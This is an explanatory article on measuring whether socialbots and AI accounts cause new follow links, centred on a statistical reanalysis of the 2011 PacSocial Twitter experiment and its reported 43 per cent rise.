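# Did the AI Cause the Tie? Measuring the Influence of Bots and AI Agents in Live Platform Experiments

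## What it means for an AI account to cause a new tie

A socialbot is software that runs a social media account and interacts with people there, often passing as a person. Since about 2010, researchers have released socialbots on live platforms to find out whether they can change whom people connect with, how much people post and what people believe. The hard part is determining which changes the bots caused. People make new connections every day without a bot's help, so counting the connections formed while a bot was running doesn't isolate the bot's effect. In a 2011 trial on Twitter (now X), new links among 2,700 users rose by about 43 per cent after nine socialbots arrived. When Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier reanalysed the data in *Understanding The Impact Of Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks* (2013), they found no evidence that the bots had caused the increase.

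The tie is usually a follow link. When user i follows user j, the platform records a tie from i to j and generally starts showing j's posts to i. The tie is directed, so j need not follow i back.

### Three routes to a tie

The simplest way a bot can cause a new tie is to attract followers of its own. In *People are Strange when you're a Stranger*, Aiello, Deplano and colleagues (2014) describe discovering this by accident on aNobii, a social network for book lovers. Their empty account, lajello, existed only to collect data, and visited other users' pages about twice a month. In July 2010 the site changed its default settings so that each visit left a trace in a guestbook that the page's owner could read. People began writing to lajello. By the end of its run, the account had 211 incoming links, which put it among the top 0.3 per cent of users.

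A bot can also introduce two humans to each other, which creates a brokered tie. In November 2011 lajello posted about 3,000 suggestions on the public walls of Italian users, each naming one person to add. The Twitter bots of 2011 similarly tweeted recommendations of one user to another. Bots that promote an organisation's account are closely related. In *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) ran 28 bots that used the language model GPT-2 to reply to tweets about sport, entertainment and lifestyle and urge the writers to follow a news outlet.

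The platform can also prompt new ties, because its ranking system suggests accounts to follow. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed experiments in which LinkedIn randomly varied its People You May Know algorithm for more than 20 million people over five years. Outside researchers rarely see such suggestions (Mitter and colleagues had no record of Twitter's), even though a bot can trigger them. Link recommenders commonly look for people two steps away in the network, so a user who follows a bot may start to get suggestions from among the accounts that the bot follows. If the user then follows one of those accounts, the bot would be partly responsible for the tie, even if it never mentioned either person.

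### With the bot and without it

A bot causes a tie if the tie forms with the bot present and would not have formed over the same days without it. For an ordered pair of users (i, j), let Y(1) equal 1 if i follows j when the bot is present and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be the same indicator when the bot is absent. Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes. The tie is AI-induced only if Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. If Y(0) = 1, the tie is organic, even if the bot recommended it the day before.

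| Y(1) | Y(0) | Kind of pair | Visible if the bot runs | Visible if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | AI-induced tie | link | no link |
| 1 | 1 | organic tie | link | link |
| 0 | 1 | organic tie that the bot prevents | no link | link |
| 0 | 0 | no tie either way | no link | no link |

Over any given period the bot either ran or did not, so a researcher sees only one of the last two columns. If the bot ran and i now follows j, the researcher can't tell from the tie itself whether it is AI-induced or organic. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the impossibility of observing both outcomes the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

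Every way around the problem requires an assumption. In Holland's example, someone flicks a switch and the light comes on. We are sure the switch caused it because we assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. A before-after comparison on a platform similarly assumes that, without the bot, people would have behaved this month as they did last month.

Sometimes the assumption is very safe. A link to the bot itself cannot exist without the bot, so all 211 of lajello's incoming links are AI-induced by definition. The assumption is nearly as safe for some of the ties it brokered. Many of lajello's messages recommended a user picked at random, and these picks made up 11 per cent of the suggestions that people took up. On a site with about 180,000 accounts, someone would be very unlikely to add a random stranger by coincidence within a day and a half of a message naming that stranger. But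 most new links on aNobii formed between people who already had a contact in common, and a link of that kind could easily follow a message by coincidence.

### From single ties to average rates

What researchers can estimate is a rate. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all the pairs under study. Since the mean of a difference is the difference of the means,

average effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

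where E stands for the average. As Holland pointed out, different people can now supply the two halves. Pairs that met the bot give information about the first term and pairs that did not give information about the second.

Suppose that 100,000 pairs with the bot produce 1,000 new links, and 100,000 comparable pairs without it produce 700. The average effect is 300 links per 100,000 pairs. In terms of the table, this effect equals the share of AI-induced ties minus the share of prevented ones, so it matches the AI-induced share only if the bot never prevents a tie. *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) derives bounds that don't require this condition. The AI-induced share is at least the average effect (or zero, if the effect is negative) and at most the smaller of E[Y(1)] and 1 − E[Y(0)]. In the example, anywhere from 300 to all 1,000 of the links could be AI-induced.

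The upper end is far-fetched, since it describes a bot that replaced all 700 organic ties with 1,000 others. Milder displacement seems likely, because a user who accepts a bot's suggestion may not add the friend they would otherwise have added that evening. Contact from a bot can also put people off. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave small symbolic awards to Reddit users, some from an apparently human account and some from a declared bot. Users who heard from the declared bot that they had won a lottery posted less over the next twelve hours than users who were not contacted. This is weak evidence, because the finding concerns posts rather than links and is one of many comparisons made without a statistical correction for their number. Still, it is a reason not to assume that bots never prevent ties.

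If the bot prevents no links and the two sets of pairs are comparable, the fraction of visible links that the bot caused is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the link rate with the bot divided by the rate without it. A rise from 700 to 1,000 is 43 per cent, the same as on Twitter in 2011, and the formula gives 30 per cent. So even if the bots had caused that whole rise, about seven in ten of the new links would have formed without them.

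"With the bot present" is also too coarse for many experiments. Operators aim bots at users, while a link belongs to two users, and the bot may have reached either, both or neither. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Design-based edge-level causal inference with machine learning assisted covariate adjustment*, therefore give each ordered pair four potential outcomes: Y(1,1), Y(1,0), Y(0,1) and Y(0,0). For a follow link, the first digit says whether the would-be follower gets the treatment and the second whether the other user does. Three contrasts follow, each averaged over the network:

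- sender effect: Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)
- receiver effect: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)
- total effect: Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

The total may not equal the sum of the other two. On aNobii, lajello's suggestions succeeded more often when it had recommended each person to the other. Aiello and colleagues thought this was mainly because the two then started talking.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference with dyadic data in randomized experiments*, use the same device to define a global average effect, which compares a platform where everyone gets the treatment with one where nobody does. Both papers assume that the only treatments that matter for a link are those of its two endpoints. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable for direct exchanges over a short time, but less so where effects spread through the network. Even under this assumption, treating one user can affect every pair that includes that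 user, which is a form of spillover.

### Confounding and the coin toss

The example took for granted that the pairs without the bot were comparable. Left to themselves, operators do not produce comparable groups. They point bots at people who post a lot, because those people give a bot something to answer, and people who post a lot also make more links. This is confounding: some third factor affects both who meets the bot and who forms ties. Say that talkative users make 9 new links a month on their own and quiet users make 5. A bot contacts only the talkative ones and adds 1 link each. The comparison then shows 10 against 5, and the bot seems to have caused 5 links when it caused 1. Holland writes the general case, for an effect that is the same for everyone, as

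observed difference = average effect + baseline gap,

where the baseline gap is the difference that the two groups would have shown with no bot at all.

Recommenders confound the measurement by design, because they pick pairs who are likely to link anyway. Besides making random suggestions, lajello used a classifier that Aiello and colleagues had trained on pairs of users who linked up by themselves. The classifier's suggestions did at least twice as well as the random ones. Part of that gap may be persuasion, but the classifier was built to find pairs with a high chance of Y(0) = 1. In the trial's main result, 52 per cent of the 361 users who made any new link in the 36 hours after the messages followed the bot's suggestion. That is about 190 people, from some 3,000 suggestions. Most of these ties were probably AI-induced, given the short window, but the exact number can't be worked out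 from these data because Aiello and colleagues describe no group of similar users who got no message.

Random assignment removes the baseline gap. If a coin toss decides which users the bot contacts, each group gets about half of the talkative users, half of the quiet ones and half of those who have just changed jobs. The researcher doesn't have to know or measure these traits, because the coin toss doesn't depend on them. It doesn't depend on users' Y(0) either, so the uncontacted group shows, on average, what the contacted group would have done without the bot. Both groups also live through the same days, so a news event that leads many users to follow new accounts raises the count in each. Some difference between the groups remains by chance, and it shrinks as the groups grow.

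Randomisation makes the groups comparable as assigned, but in practice a bot never reaches everyone in its group. The bots of Askari and colleagues could reply only to people whose tweets contained keywords on certain topics. Of the 28,457 users in the sample, 6,477 did not tweet at all during the two weeks and another 3,674 never used a keyword, so the bots could not reply to more than a third of the sample. Dropping those users from the treatment groups alone would bring back the talkative-user problem. The standard remedy is to estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not each user saw or used the treatment. It is usually smaller than the effect on the people reached. If a bot reaches two thirds of its group and has no effect on the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is two thirds of the effect on those it reached.

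Askari and colleagues reported both kinds of estimate. By intention to treat, users assigned to bots with male names and photographs followed significantly more news accounts than the control group, while those assigned to female-presenting bots did not. Among users who had received a reply, those assigned to male bots followed 0.69 more accounts than the control group, and those assigned to female bots followed 0.75 more. Unlike the intention-to-treat estimates, these required reweighting the groups on four measures of account size and activity, so they are reliable only if those measures capture the relevant differences between the groups.

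Oda and colleagues could tell that a recipient had noticed an award only if the recipient wrote back. Among those who did, the awards seemed to work better, and recipients whom the human account praised for their moral sense posted more than the control group. But people who wrote back were already on the site and willing to write, which may explain the difference. I would put more weight on the full comparison, where no award raised activity.

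### Contact, network and belief

Studies of bots measure at least three things, and write-ups often switch from one to another. Contact means a person noticed the AI account and responded to it, such as by replying. A changed network has ties that would not have existed without the AI account, or lacks ties that would have. A changed belief means the person now thinks something different about the world.

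Contact is the easiest response for an account to get. On aNobii, 1,263 users wrote on lajello's wall, about six times the number of links it received. On Reddit, many award recipients sent a private message of thanks, more often to the human account than to the bot, but the awards did not make people post more. A reply rate is weak evidence of influence in any stronger sense.

Researchers who find that an AI account changed a network still have to test whether it changed beliefs. Askari and colleagues counted follows, likes and posts, but did not measure attitudes. They found a small rise in the following of news accounts and no change in how much people posted about politics. Beliefs can change after a network does. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reports that users who took up encouragement to engage with news accounts gained in all three. But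 confounding returns at this step. *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data* (2026) points out that the traits that lead people to form ties may also affect the outcomes that researchers later measure. People who care about current affairs follow more news accounts and also know more to begin with, so comparing followers with non-followers would overstate how much people learned from following. To find out whether an AI account changed beliefs, researchers have to randomise contact with it and then measure the beliefs of everyone they assigned, including people who never followed anybody new.

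## The 2011 Twitter socialbot experiment and its 43 per cent rise

In the autumn of 2011, Max Nanis, Ian Pearce and Tim Hwang of the Pacific Social Architecting Corporation, a three-researcher company in San Francisco, ran nine socialbots on Twitter for three weeks to see whether bots could get people to follow one another. They reported the 43 per cent rise in a white paper, *PacSocial: Field Test Report*, dated 15 November 2011. Its figures now circulate mainly through news stories from the time and through Mitter and colleagues, who received the data from the company. These accounts disagree on several points, some of which affect what the 43 per cent means.

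### The contest that came first

The company grew out of the Web Ecology Project, an independent research group that Hwang directed. According to a Technology Review story that CIOL reprinted, social media consultants were telling clients they could increase "community engagement", and Hwang's group wondered whether anyone could measure such claims. Early in 2011 the group held a contest called Socialbots. In *Experiments show how good they are at creating human interaction on Net*, Hwang told Staub (2011) that the organisers wanted to see whether bots could have a "statistically significant and reliable effect" on how people connect and talk.

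Wagner, Mitter and colleagues (2012), in *When social bots attack*, describe the rules of the contest. Three teams spent two weeks building bots, which then ran without human help among 500 Twitter users from 23 January to 5 February, except for one day at the halfway point when the teams could change their code. A team's lead bot earned one point for every target who followed it and three points for every reply, mention or retweet. The teams were not allowed to tell the targets about the contest. Grossman (2012), in *Experiments with Socialbots*, objected that the organisers talked of experimenting with bots when the teams were experimenting on people.

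The winner was @JamesMTitus, supposedly a young cat lover from New Zealand. It followed all 500 targets at the start, sent them random questions in the second week and answered their replies with stock phrases such as "sweet as". It finished with 701 points, from 107 follows and 198 responses, while the other two teams scored 183 and 170. A rival team set up an account to warn the targets that James was a bot. In *Socialbots*, by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis, the winning team recalled that the warnings brought it a net gain in points, because people wrote to James to ask whether it was true.

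All of these points measure contact with a bot. The winning team nevertheless wrote that the bots had reshaped the network of the 500 targets, and *Are You Following a Bot?* reports that graphs drawn afterwards showed the bots at its centre. That is weak evidence of influence, since any account that follows 500 people and gets a hundred of them to follow back will appear near the centre of their network. Follows between targets didn't count towards the score, so the contest couldn't show whether the bots had changed the connections between them.

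The choice of targets also matters because the same people designed the later experiment. Hwang told On the Media that the organisers began with a hundred people who loved talking about cats, then added some of their friends at random and some of the friends' friends. He called the result a "semi-connected network". A losing contestant's memoir, *What Losing a Socialbots Competition Taught Me About Humans & Social Networking* (2011), describes the 500 as a random sample, but the random picks were all made within that circle.

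The contestant's team also estimated that more than 80 of the 500 accounts were automated. This fits Wagner and colleagues' finding that 87 targets first responded to a bot on the second day of the contest, possibly because they used software that follows back automatically. If the 2,700 targets of the autumn experiment included a similar share of automated accounts, some of the "human-to-human" follows in its main result were links between automated accounts.

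### Nine bots and 2,700 targets

For the autumn experiment, Nanis, Pearce and Hwang drew up nine target groups of 300 accounts each. They recorded new follows within each group for 33 days without any bots, starting on 19 September 2011. On 22 October they released one bot into each group and kept counting for another 21 days. The count therefore ended on 11 November, four days before the date on the white paper.

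Mitter and colleagues also call this experiment a competition, but it seems to have had no competing teams. MediaPost's *Twitter Bots Match People Based On Keywords In Tweet* reports that all nine bots ran on the same settings. Two of the three researchers who worked with Mitter on the contest data also worked on the later reanalysis, so the label may have carried over from one dataset to the other.

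Each bot posted about 36 tweets and followed about 19 accounts a day. Over three weeks, this comes to some 6,800 tweets from the nine bots and about 400 follows by each. Since each group had only 300 members, a bot that followed a new account each time must also have followed at least a hundred people outside its group.

Some of the tweets were retweets of other users. Others were introductions, in which the bot replied to one target and mentioned a second. Mitter and colleagues give the typical form as "@UserA - you would like my #friend @UserB". Some tweets recommended several people at once. It is uncertain how the bots chose whom to introduce to each other. Mitter and colleagues, who had the data, did not know. MediaPost's headline described the bots as matching people by keywords, but the same article reported that the company had only begun to develop functions for working out users'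 interests.

The bots attracted 561 followers in the 21 days, an average of 62 each. The most popular bot had 92 and the least popular 45. Most of these followers were not targets. According to MediaPost, a bot gained about 16 followers from its own group of 300, or about 144 for all nine bots. Mitter and colleagues count 192 targets who followed a bot. The higher figure could include targets who followed another group's bot, or who followed one after the official end, because the bots stayed active and the dataset extends past that date. On either count, more than nine in ten targets never followed a bot.

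A target could have encountered a bot without following it, for instance by receiving one of its introductions. Mitter and colleagues found that 232 targets communicated with a bot, again fewer than one in ten. So if the bots caused the whole rise in links, they did it either through a small minority of users or through people who acted on a bot's message without answering it.

### The reported rise

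In Communications of the ACM's *Researchers Use Social Bots To Expand Twitter Networks and Influence People*, Hwang said the 43 per cent increase was "totally shocking to us" and concluded that bots could change how humans behave towards each other. The three researchers went further in their white paper, which Lebkowsky quotes in *Bots can shape social interaction*. They called the findings the "first successful attempts at automatically and programmatically shaping the topology of online communities", though they conceded that each bot had connected only a small portion of its group. Hwang next planned to use perhaps 200 bots to introduce two groups of 10,000 people to each other.

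The 43 per cent rise was in new follows between members of the same target group, not counting follows of the bots. The Daily Dot instead reported that a bot's retweet could raise the original user's follower count by 43 per cent, an effect the experiment did not estimate.

The underlying numbers are unclear because two sources give very different figures. Communications of the ACM gives an average of 626 new follows a day in the period without bots and 901 in the period with them. Mitter and colleagues give 5.49 and 7.62 a day for all nine groups combined.

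| | Without bots | With bots |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 33 | 21 |
| New links a day, nine groups together (Mitter and colleagues) | 5.49 | 7.62 |
| The same, per group | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| New links in the whole period | about 181 | about 160 |
| New follows a day, average over groups (Communications of the ACM) | 626 | 901 |

The magazine most likely dropped a decimal point from the white paper's figures, which would have been 0.626 and 0.901 links per group per day. This is an inference, but the digits are close to the per-group rates in the later data, and the printed figures are hardly believable. A group of 300 accounts has 300 × 299 = 89,700 possible follow links. At 626 links a day for 33 days and then 901 a day for 21, about 44 per cent of all possible links in every group would have formed within eight weeks.

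With the decimal point restored, the two sources still differ. The magazine's figures imply a rise of just under 44 per cent, in line with the white paper, while Mitter and colleagues' figures imply 39 per cent. The two teams may have counted slightly differently. The calculations below use the later data because they include totals for all nine groups.

The rise was small in absolute terms. If the earlier rate had continued, about 115 new links would have formed during the 21 days with bots. About 160 formed, so the increase was some 45 extra follows among 2,700 people, or about five per group.

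One group's connection rate rose by 355 per cent, according to *Twitter bots as community organizers* (2012), a digest of the Technology Review story. How much of the overall rise this explains depends on the group's starting rate, which none of these accounts gives. If the group started at the average of 0.61 links a day, it would have ended at about 2.78, a gain of 2.17. All nine groups together gained only 2.13, so this group would account for the entire rise.

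If the group started at half the average rate, it would account for about half of the rise. It would have gone from ten links in 33 days to 29 in the next 21, and a few users discovering each other's circles could produce a burst of that size. If it started lower still, the percentage means very little, because going from two links in the first period to six in the second would be a rise of 371 per cent. The bots all ran on the same settings, so the group must have stood out because of its members, how they happened to respond to their bot, or chance.

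### Random groups and random treatment

The Technology Review story describes the target groups as "randomly assigned", which makes the experiment sound like a randomised trial, but a second paper from the reanalysts suggests that the targets already had some connection with each other. *A Categorization Scheme for Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks* (Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier, 2013) sorts bot attacks by how the attacker chose the targets, and lists this experiment among those whose targets form a collection "by Social Relations". This is weak evidence, because it is only one entry in a short classification table.

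The link counts also suggest that the targets shared friends or interests. If each of the 2,700 targets had followed five new accounts a day, picked at random from a hundred million, only about 0.04 follows a day in total would have gone to someone in the follower's own group of 300. The observed rate before the bots arrived was 5.49 a day, more than a hundred times as high. People do not pick accounts at random, and active users attract more followers than others, but these facts alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

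The two descriptions are compatible if the company first collected people from connected parts of Twitter, as it had for the contest, and then divided them into nine groups at random. They conflict if it built each group from a separate circle of acquaintances. In that case, the groups could have differed in how fast their members were already connecting, and an event that mattered to one circle could have affected only that group.

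Which account is right makes little difference to interpreting the 43 per cent rise. If a hospital assigned its patients to nine wards at random and gave every ward the same drug on the same morning, it could fairly compare the wards with one another, because random assignment makes them alike. But if the patients felt better a week later, the random assignment wouldn't help the hospital tell whether the drug or the weather was responsible.

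The same point in symbols: let the expected number of new links in group g on day t be

links(g, t) = a(g) × s(t) × b^D(g, t).

Here a(g) is group g's usual rate, and s(t) stands for anything that raises or lowers linking in all groups on day t. D(g, t) is 1 if a bot is running in group g on day t and 0 otherwise, and b is the factor by which a bot multiplies the rate. If the bots do nothing, b equals 1. Dividing the users at random makes a(g) similar across groups. To separate b from s(t), however, a researcher needs days on which D is 1 in some groups and 0 in others. The experiment had none, because D was 0 in every group up to 21 October and 1 in every group from 22 October.

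The operators had a control period but did not randomly assign which groups got a bot. Several news stories mention the control period as though it were an untreated control group. It allows only a before-after comparison, which cannot separate the bots' effect from the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods.

### How precise the estimate is

Chance alone will make two periods differ, so it is worth asking how much of the rise chance could explain. The estimate is the ratio of the two daily rates:

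(160 / 21) ÷ (181 / 33) = 7.62 / 5.49 ≈ 1.39.

If links arrive independently of each other at a steady rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then approximately

√(1/181 + 1/160) ≈ 0.109.

The logarithm of 1.39 is about 0.33. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1.12 to 1.72, which corresponds to a rise in the link rate of between 12 and 72 per cent. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase. Mitter and colleagues also describe the increase reported in the white paper as significant.

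But links on Twitter don't arrive independently. When one user follows another, the second often follows back, and someone who finds an active group may follow several of its members in an evening. Suppose links always came in batches of three. The count of links would then have three times the mean of the number of batches and nine times its variance, so the variance of the count would be three times its mean. The standard error would grow by a factor of the square root of three, to about 0.188, and the interval would widen to about 0.96 to 2.01, which includes 1, the value for no change.

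A variance of three times the mean is only an illustration. The interval includes 1 if the variance exceeds roughly 2.4 times the mean, and anyone with the daily counts for each group could check whether it does. The 355 per cent rise in one group is a reason to expect clumping, unless that group started with only a few links.

The result also depends on when the counting stops. Because the bots were still active after the official 21 days, Mitter and colleagues calculated the rate for a modified experimental phase that lasted until their follow data ran out. The average was 6.76 links a day, 23 per cent above the period without bots. This smaller rise could mean that the bots' effect weakened after the most willing targets had responded, or that a temporary burst of linking unrelated to the bots had faded.

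Neither interval accounts for a shock common to all nine groups. In the notation above, the ratio of 1.39 estimates b multiplied by the change in s, the factor by which linking would have changed between the two periods without the bots. If s stayed level, the bots raised the rate by 39 per cent. If s rose by 20 per cent, they raised it by 16 per cent. If s rose by 39 per cent, they had no effect, and if it rose by 50 per cent, they reduced linking by about 7 per cent. All four cases fit the 181 and 160 links equally well. A news event, a change in Twitter's follow suggestions or ordinary month-to-month variation could have changed s.

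A larger experiment of the same design would have had the same problem. With ninety groups instead of nine and the same rates in each, the narrower interval would have shrunk to about 1.30 to 1.49. The added groups would have given a more precise estimate of the product of the two factors, but they would not have helped separate one factor from the other, because all ninety would have gone through the same autumn and received their bots on the same day.

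## Tracing what came before each new link

The 2011 totals could not show whether the bots or something else caused the rise, so Mitter and colleagues examined the new links one at a time. They searched the Twitter records for an account that had already connected the two users in some way, such as by mentioning both in a tweet. If the bots had driven the rise, they should have appeared often in the links' histories, but they appeared in about one in eight of the links the researchers traced.

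Such a search gives each new link a preceding-contact label, which identifies the account, if any, that had connected the two users beforehand. Online shops and advertisers assign credit for sales in much the same way. However, a bot can come before a link without causing it, or cause one without leaving a trace in the records.

### How a link gets its label

Suppose that A, one of the 2,700 targets, starts following B, a member of the same group. Mitter and colleagues first checked whether B already followed A or the two had already communicated. If so, they excluded the link from the analysis, reasoning that A and B knew each other and needed no go-between.

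For every other link they looked for a mediator, meaning an account that could have brought B to A's attention. They searched for three routes:

1. The mediator mentioned A and B together in one tweet, and A then followed B.
2. A followed the mediator, the mediator followed B, and A then followed B.
3. A followed the mediator, the mediator replied to, mentioned or retweeted B, and A then followed B.

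The bots' introductions belong to the first route. The other two don't require a recommendation. If a bot followed B, it opened the second route to B for all its followers.

The label then depended on who the mediators were: humans only, bots only, both, or none on record. A human mediator had to belong to the target group of 300 accounts, so if A had discovered B through a friend outside the group, the friend didn't count. The definitions also set no time limit, so a bot's tweet could count whether it came an hour or several weeks before the link.

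Mitter and colleagues applied the labels to the 33 days without bots, the official 21 days with bots, and a longer phase that began at the same time as those 21 days but lasted 33 days, until their follow data ended. The percentages below are shares of the links left after the first step.

| New links a day, nine groups together | Without bots | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new links | 5.49 | 7.62 | 6.76 |
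| Removed for direct interaction | 2.12 | 2.71 | 2.55 |
| Left to trace | 3.36 | 4.91 | 4.21 |
| Human only | 1.49 (44.1%) | 1.81 (36.9%) | 1.46 (34.5%) |
| Bot only | 0 | 0.33 (6.8%) | 0.49 (11.5%) |
| Bot and human | 0 | 0.29 (5.8%) | 0.49 (11.5%) |
| No visible predecessor | 1.88 (55.9%) | 2.48 (50.5%) | 1.79 (42.5%) |

### What the rise consisted of

Traced links rose from 3.36 to 4.91 a day in the first phase, an increase of about 1.54 before rounding. Links with no visible predecessor accounted for 0.60 of the increase, those with only a bot before them for 0.33, those with only a human for 0.32, and those with both for 0.29. Links between people who had already interacted, not counted above, rose by 0.59 a day.

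Over 21 days, 0.33 links a day comes to seven links and 0.29 comes to six, so the bots' total visible contribution was only 13 links among 2,700 people.

Mitter and colleagues concluded that the observable impact of the bots was low while the rise was high, and they found no evidence that the bots caused it. They thought events outside Twitter might have played an important part. But their wording is inconsistent. They describe the bot-only links in one passage as "most likely caused by socialbot mediators", and elsewhere say only that the bots possibly caused them. In their abstract they write that bots may be able to shape the network. In the first description, they treat the bot-only label as identifying a cause, which it can't do.

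They also compare the bot-only share of 6.8 per cent with the large rise in links, which may understate the bots' importance. Only the excess over the old rate needs explaining, and that was 1.54 of the 4.91 links a day, or 31 per cent. Links with a bot in their history, with or without a human, made up 13 per cent. If the bots caused all of these links and no others, they caused about two fifths of the excess in traced links, or three tenths of the rise in all links.

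That still leaves most of the rise unexplained. Without any of the bot-labelled links, there were still 7.0 links a day, 28 per cent above the rate before the bots arrived. Either something other than the bots raised linking that autumn, or the bots raised it in ways that the three routes don't cover.

The large share of links with no visible predecessor doesn't help to choose between these explanations. Only members of the same group of 300 could count as human mediators, and the method found no predecessor for 56 per cent of links before the bots arrived, an even larger share than afterwards. The daily number of such links did go up, but any of them could have come from a news event, a friend outside the group, Twitter's own suggestions or a bot.

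### The twelve days after the official end

Bots had a larger visible role in the second phase, when 23 per cent of the traced links had a bot in their history. Mitter and colleagues suggested that bots might cause a larger share of links if they ran for longer. They did not examine the additional days separately, but the second phase contains the first, so subtracting the first phase's figures from the second's gives the figures for the last 12 days.

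The published rates are rounded, so the results below may contain rounding errors. But each rate multiplied by its number of days is very close to a whole number, so the counts are probably right.

| Number of new links | 33 days without bots | First 21 days with bots | Last 12 days with bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new links | 181 | 160 | 63 |
| Removed for direct interaction | 70 | 57 | 27 |
| Human only | 49 | 38 | 10 |
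| Bot only | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Bot and human | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| No visible predecessor | 62 | 52 | 7 |
| All new links, per day | 5.49 | 7.62 | 5.25 |
| Links with a bot before them, per day | 0 | 0.62 | 1.58 |

In the last 12 days, the total fell to about 5.3 links a day, slightly below the rate before any bot existed. Links with a bot before them rose to about 1.6 a day over the same period, more than half of the 3.0 left to trace. The bots' labelled share had quadrupled even though the total was no longer elevated.

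If the bots caused every link that carried a bot label and no others, other causes would have produced 5.5 links a day before the bots arrived, 7.0 in the first three weeks with them and 3.7 in the last 12 days. Those causes would have had to push linking about a quarter above its earlier rate and then a third below it. That could happen, but there is a simpler explanation.

Targets' contact with the bots accumulated over time. Once a target follows a bot, any later link from that target to someone the bot follows gets a bot label, however the target found that person. Links that would earlier have counted as human-only or untraced would therefore move into the bot categories. This is consistent with the counts, since human-only and untraced links both fell well below their earlier daily rates.

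We can roughly estimate how many of the traced links would carry a bot label by coincidence. Each bot followed about 19 accounts a day, so it had time to follow everyone in its group within three weeks. If it did, the second route was open from every target who followed the bot to every other member of the group. Mitter and colleagues counted 192 targets who followed a bot, or 7 per cent of the 2,700. If all targets formed links at the same rate, about 7 per cent of the traced links would carry a bot label by coincidence, plus a few more because of the bots' introductions. The actual share in the last 12 days was 53 per cent. For coincidence alone to produce that, the bots' followers would have had to form links at around seven times the average rate.

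That is a lot, but not absurd, because people who follow an unknown account that has just tweeted at them probably follow many others too. The data could settle the question, because they cover the same 192 users for 33 days before the bots arrived. If those users were already forming links several times as fast as everyone else, coincidence would be enough to explain the result.

If they weren't, the bots probably caused some of these links. The flat total would then suggest displacement, in which the bots changed whom people followed but not how many people they followed. All of this depends on 19 links, and a few busy users could have made most of them.

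### How often a predecessor turns up by chance

Researchers had a way to estimate such coincidences before the 2011 experiment. Romero and Kleinberg (2010), in *The Directed Closure Process in Hybrid Social-Information Networks*, studied links that complete a two-step path: A follows B, B follows C, and A then follows C. This pattern matches Mitter and colleagues' second route. Such a link suggests that A found C through B, but some links will complete a two-step path no matter what order people make them in.

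Consider the three links A→B, B→C and A→C. If they arrive in random order, A→C comes last one time in three, so a third of such links would seem to have a mediator even if none did. The chance grows with the number of possible mediators. Give each link a random arrival time between 0 and 1, and suppose A→C arrives at time t. The two links that run through one particular mediator are both in place by then with probability t². With k possible mediators, the chance that at least one path is already complete is

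1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − t²)ᵏ dt.

This equals 0.33 for one mediator, 0.54 for three and 0.73 for ten.

Romero and Kleinberg estimated this baseline by simulation and compared it with real links from the followers of Twitter users who had 10,000 to 50,000 followers each. The real links completed a path more often than the random order predicted when a follower had only a few possible mediators, but closely matched the prediction when there were many. So when many mediators could have connected A to C, finding that one of them came first may be no evidence of how A found C.

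Mitter and colleagues did not compare their labels with such a baseline. A random order would not suit the bots, because they all started on the same day. As a rough substitute, someone with the data could pretend that the bots' follows and tweets had happened a month earlier and count how many links from the period without bots would then carry a bot label. All of those labels would be false, so their number would be an estimate of how many to expect from coincidence.

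*Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds* (Sharma and Cosley, 2016) builds a baseline from other users, with data from Last.fm, Goodreads, Flixster and Flickr. On these sites, users see a feed of what their friends have listened to, read, watched or liked. A user who acts on an item that has just appeared in the feed may be copying a friend, but friends tend to have similar tastes, so the user might have chosen the same item without seeing the feed.

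For each friend, Sharma and Cosley found a stranger who was about as active as the friend and whose past choices overlapped with the user's about as much. They then assembled an imaginary feed from the strangers' actions and counted how often the user seemed to copy it. The user had never seen these actions, so any "copying" was coincidence. Subtracting this coincidental copying from the apparent copying of friends gave an estimate of real influence, which was below 1 per cent of all actions on every site. Counting all apparent copying of friends as influence gave a higher figure, often much higher.

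Sharma and Cosley acknowledge that this correction is incomplete. Two friends who go to the same concert may both play the band's songs the next day, while a matched stranger would not. The estimate therefore still counts some coincidence as influence, which makes the finding of little influence more convincing. Their method also detects only copying from the feed, so it would miss other kinds of influence.

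### Effects that leave no label

Labels can also miss links that a bot did cause. For any period,

links caused = links labelled − coincidences + missed links.

In the first phase, 13 links carried a bot label. It is impossible to tell from the records how many of these were coincidences, and bots could in principle have caused any of the other 147 links too. The comparison with the earlier period gives an excess of about 45 links. If the bots caused all of it, they caused at least 32 links that carry no bot label.

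Some of the removed links could be follow-backs. If a bot persuades A to follow B and B then follows A, the bot has caused two links, but the first step removes the second because A already followed B. The removed category grew by about 12 links relative to its earlier rate. Follow-backs to all 13 bot-labelled links would account for the whole increase, though it is unlikely that every one of them drew a follow-back.

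A bot's introduction can also start a conversation. If A and B reply to each other before either follows the other, the method again treats them as people who already knew each other. The first step then removes the kind of tie that the bots' designers were trying to create.

Other effects would be mislabeled. Once a bot has introduced A to B, A's followers may notice B and follow too. Their links to B are labeled human because A is the visible mediator, even though perhaps none would have formed without the bot. The third route also doesn't cover users who see a bot's exchange with B without following the bot.

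The bots may have made people more active in general. Someone who gets a question from a stranger might open Twitter more often that week, read more and follow more people, none of whom the bot mentioned. Links of this kind would be spread across all the categories. The first phase is consistent with this, since human-only links, untraced links and links after direct interaction all rose by between a fifth and a third.

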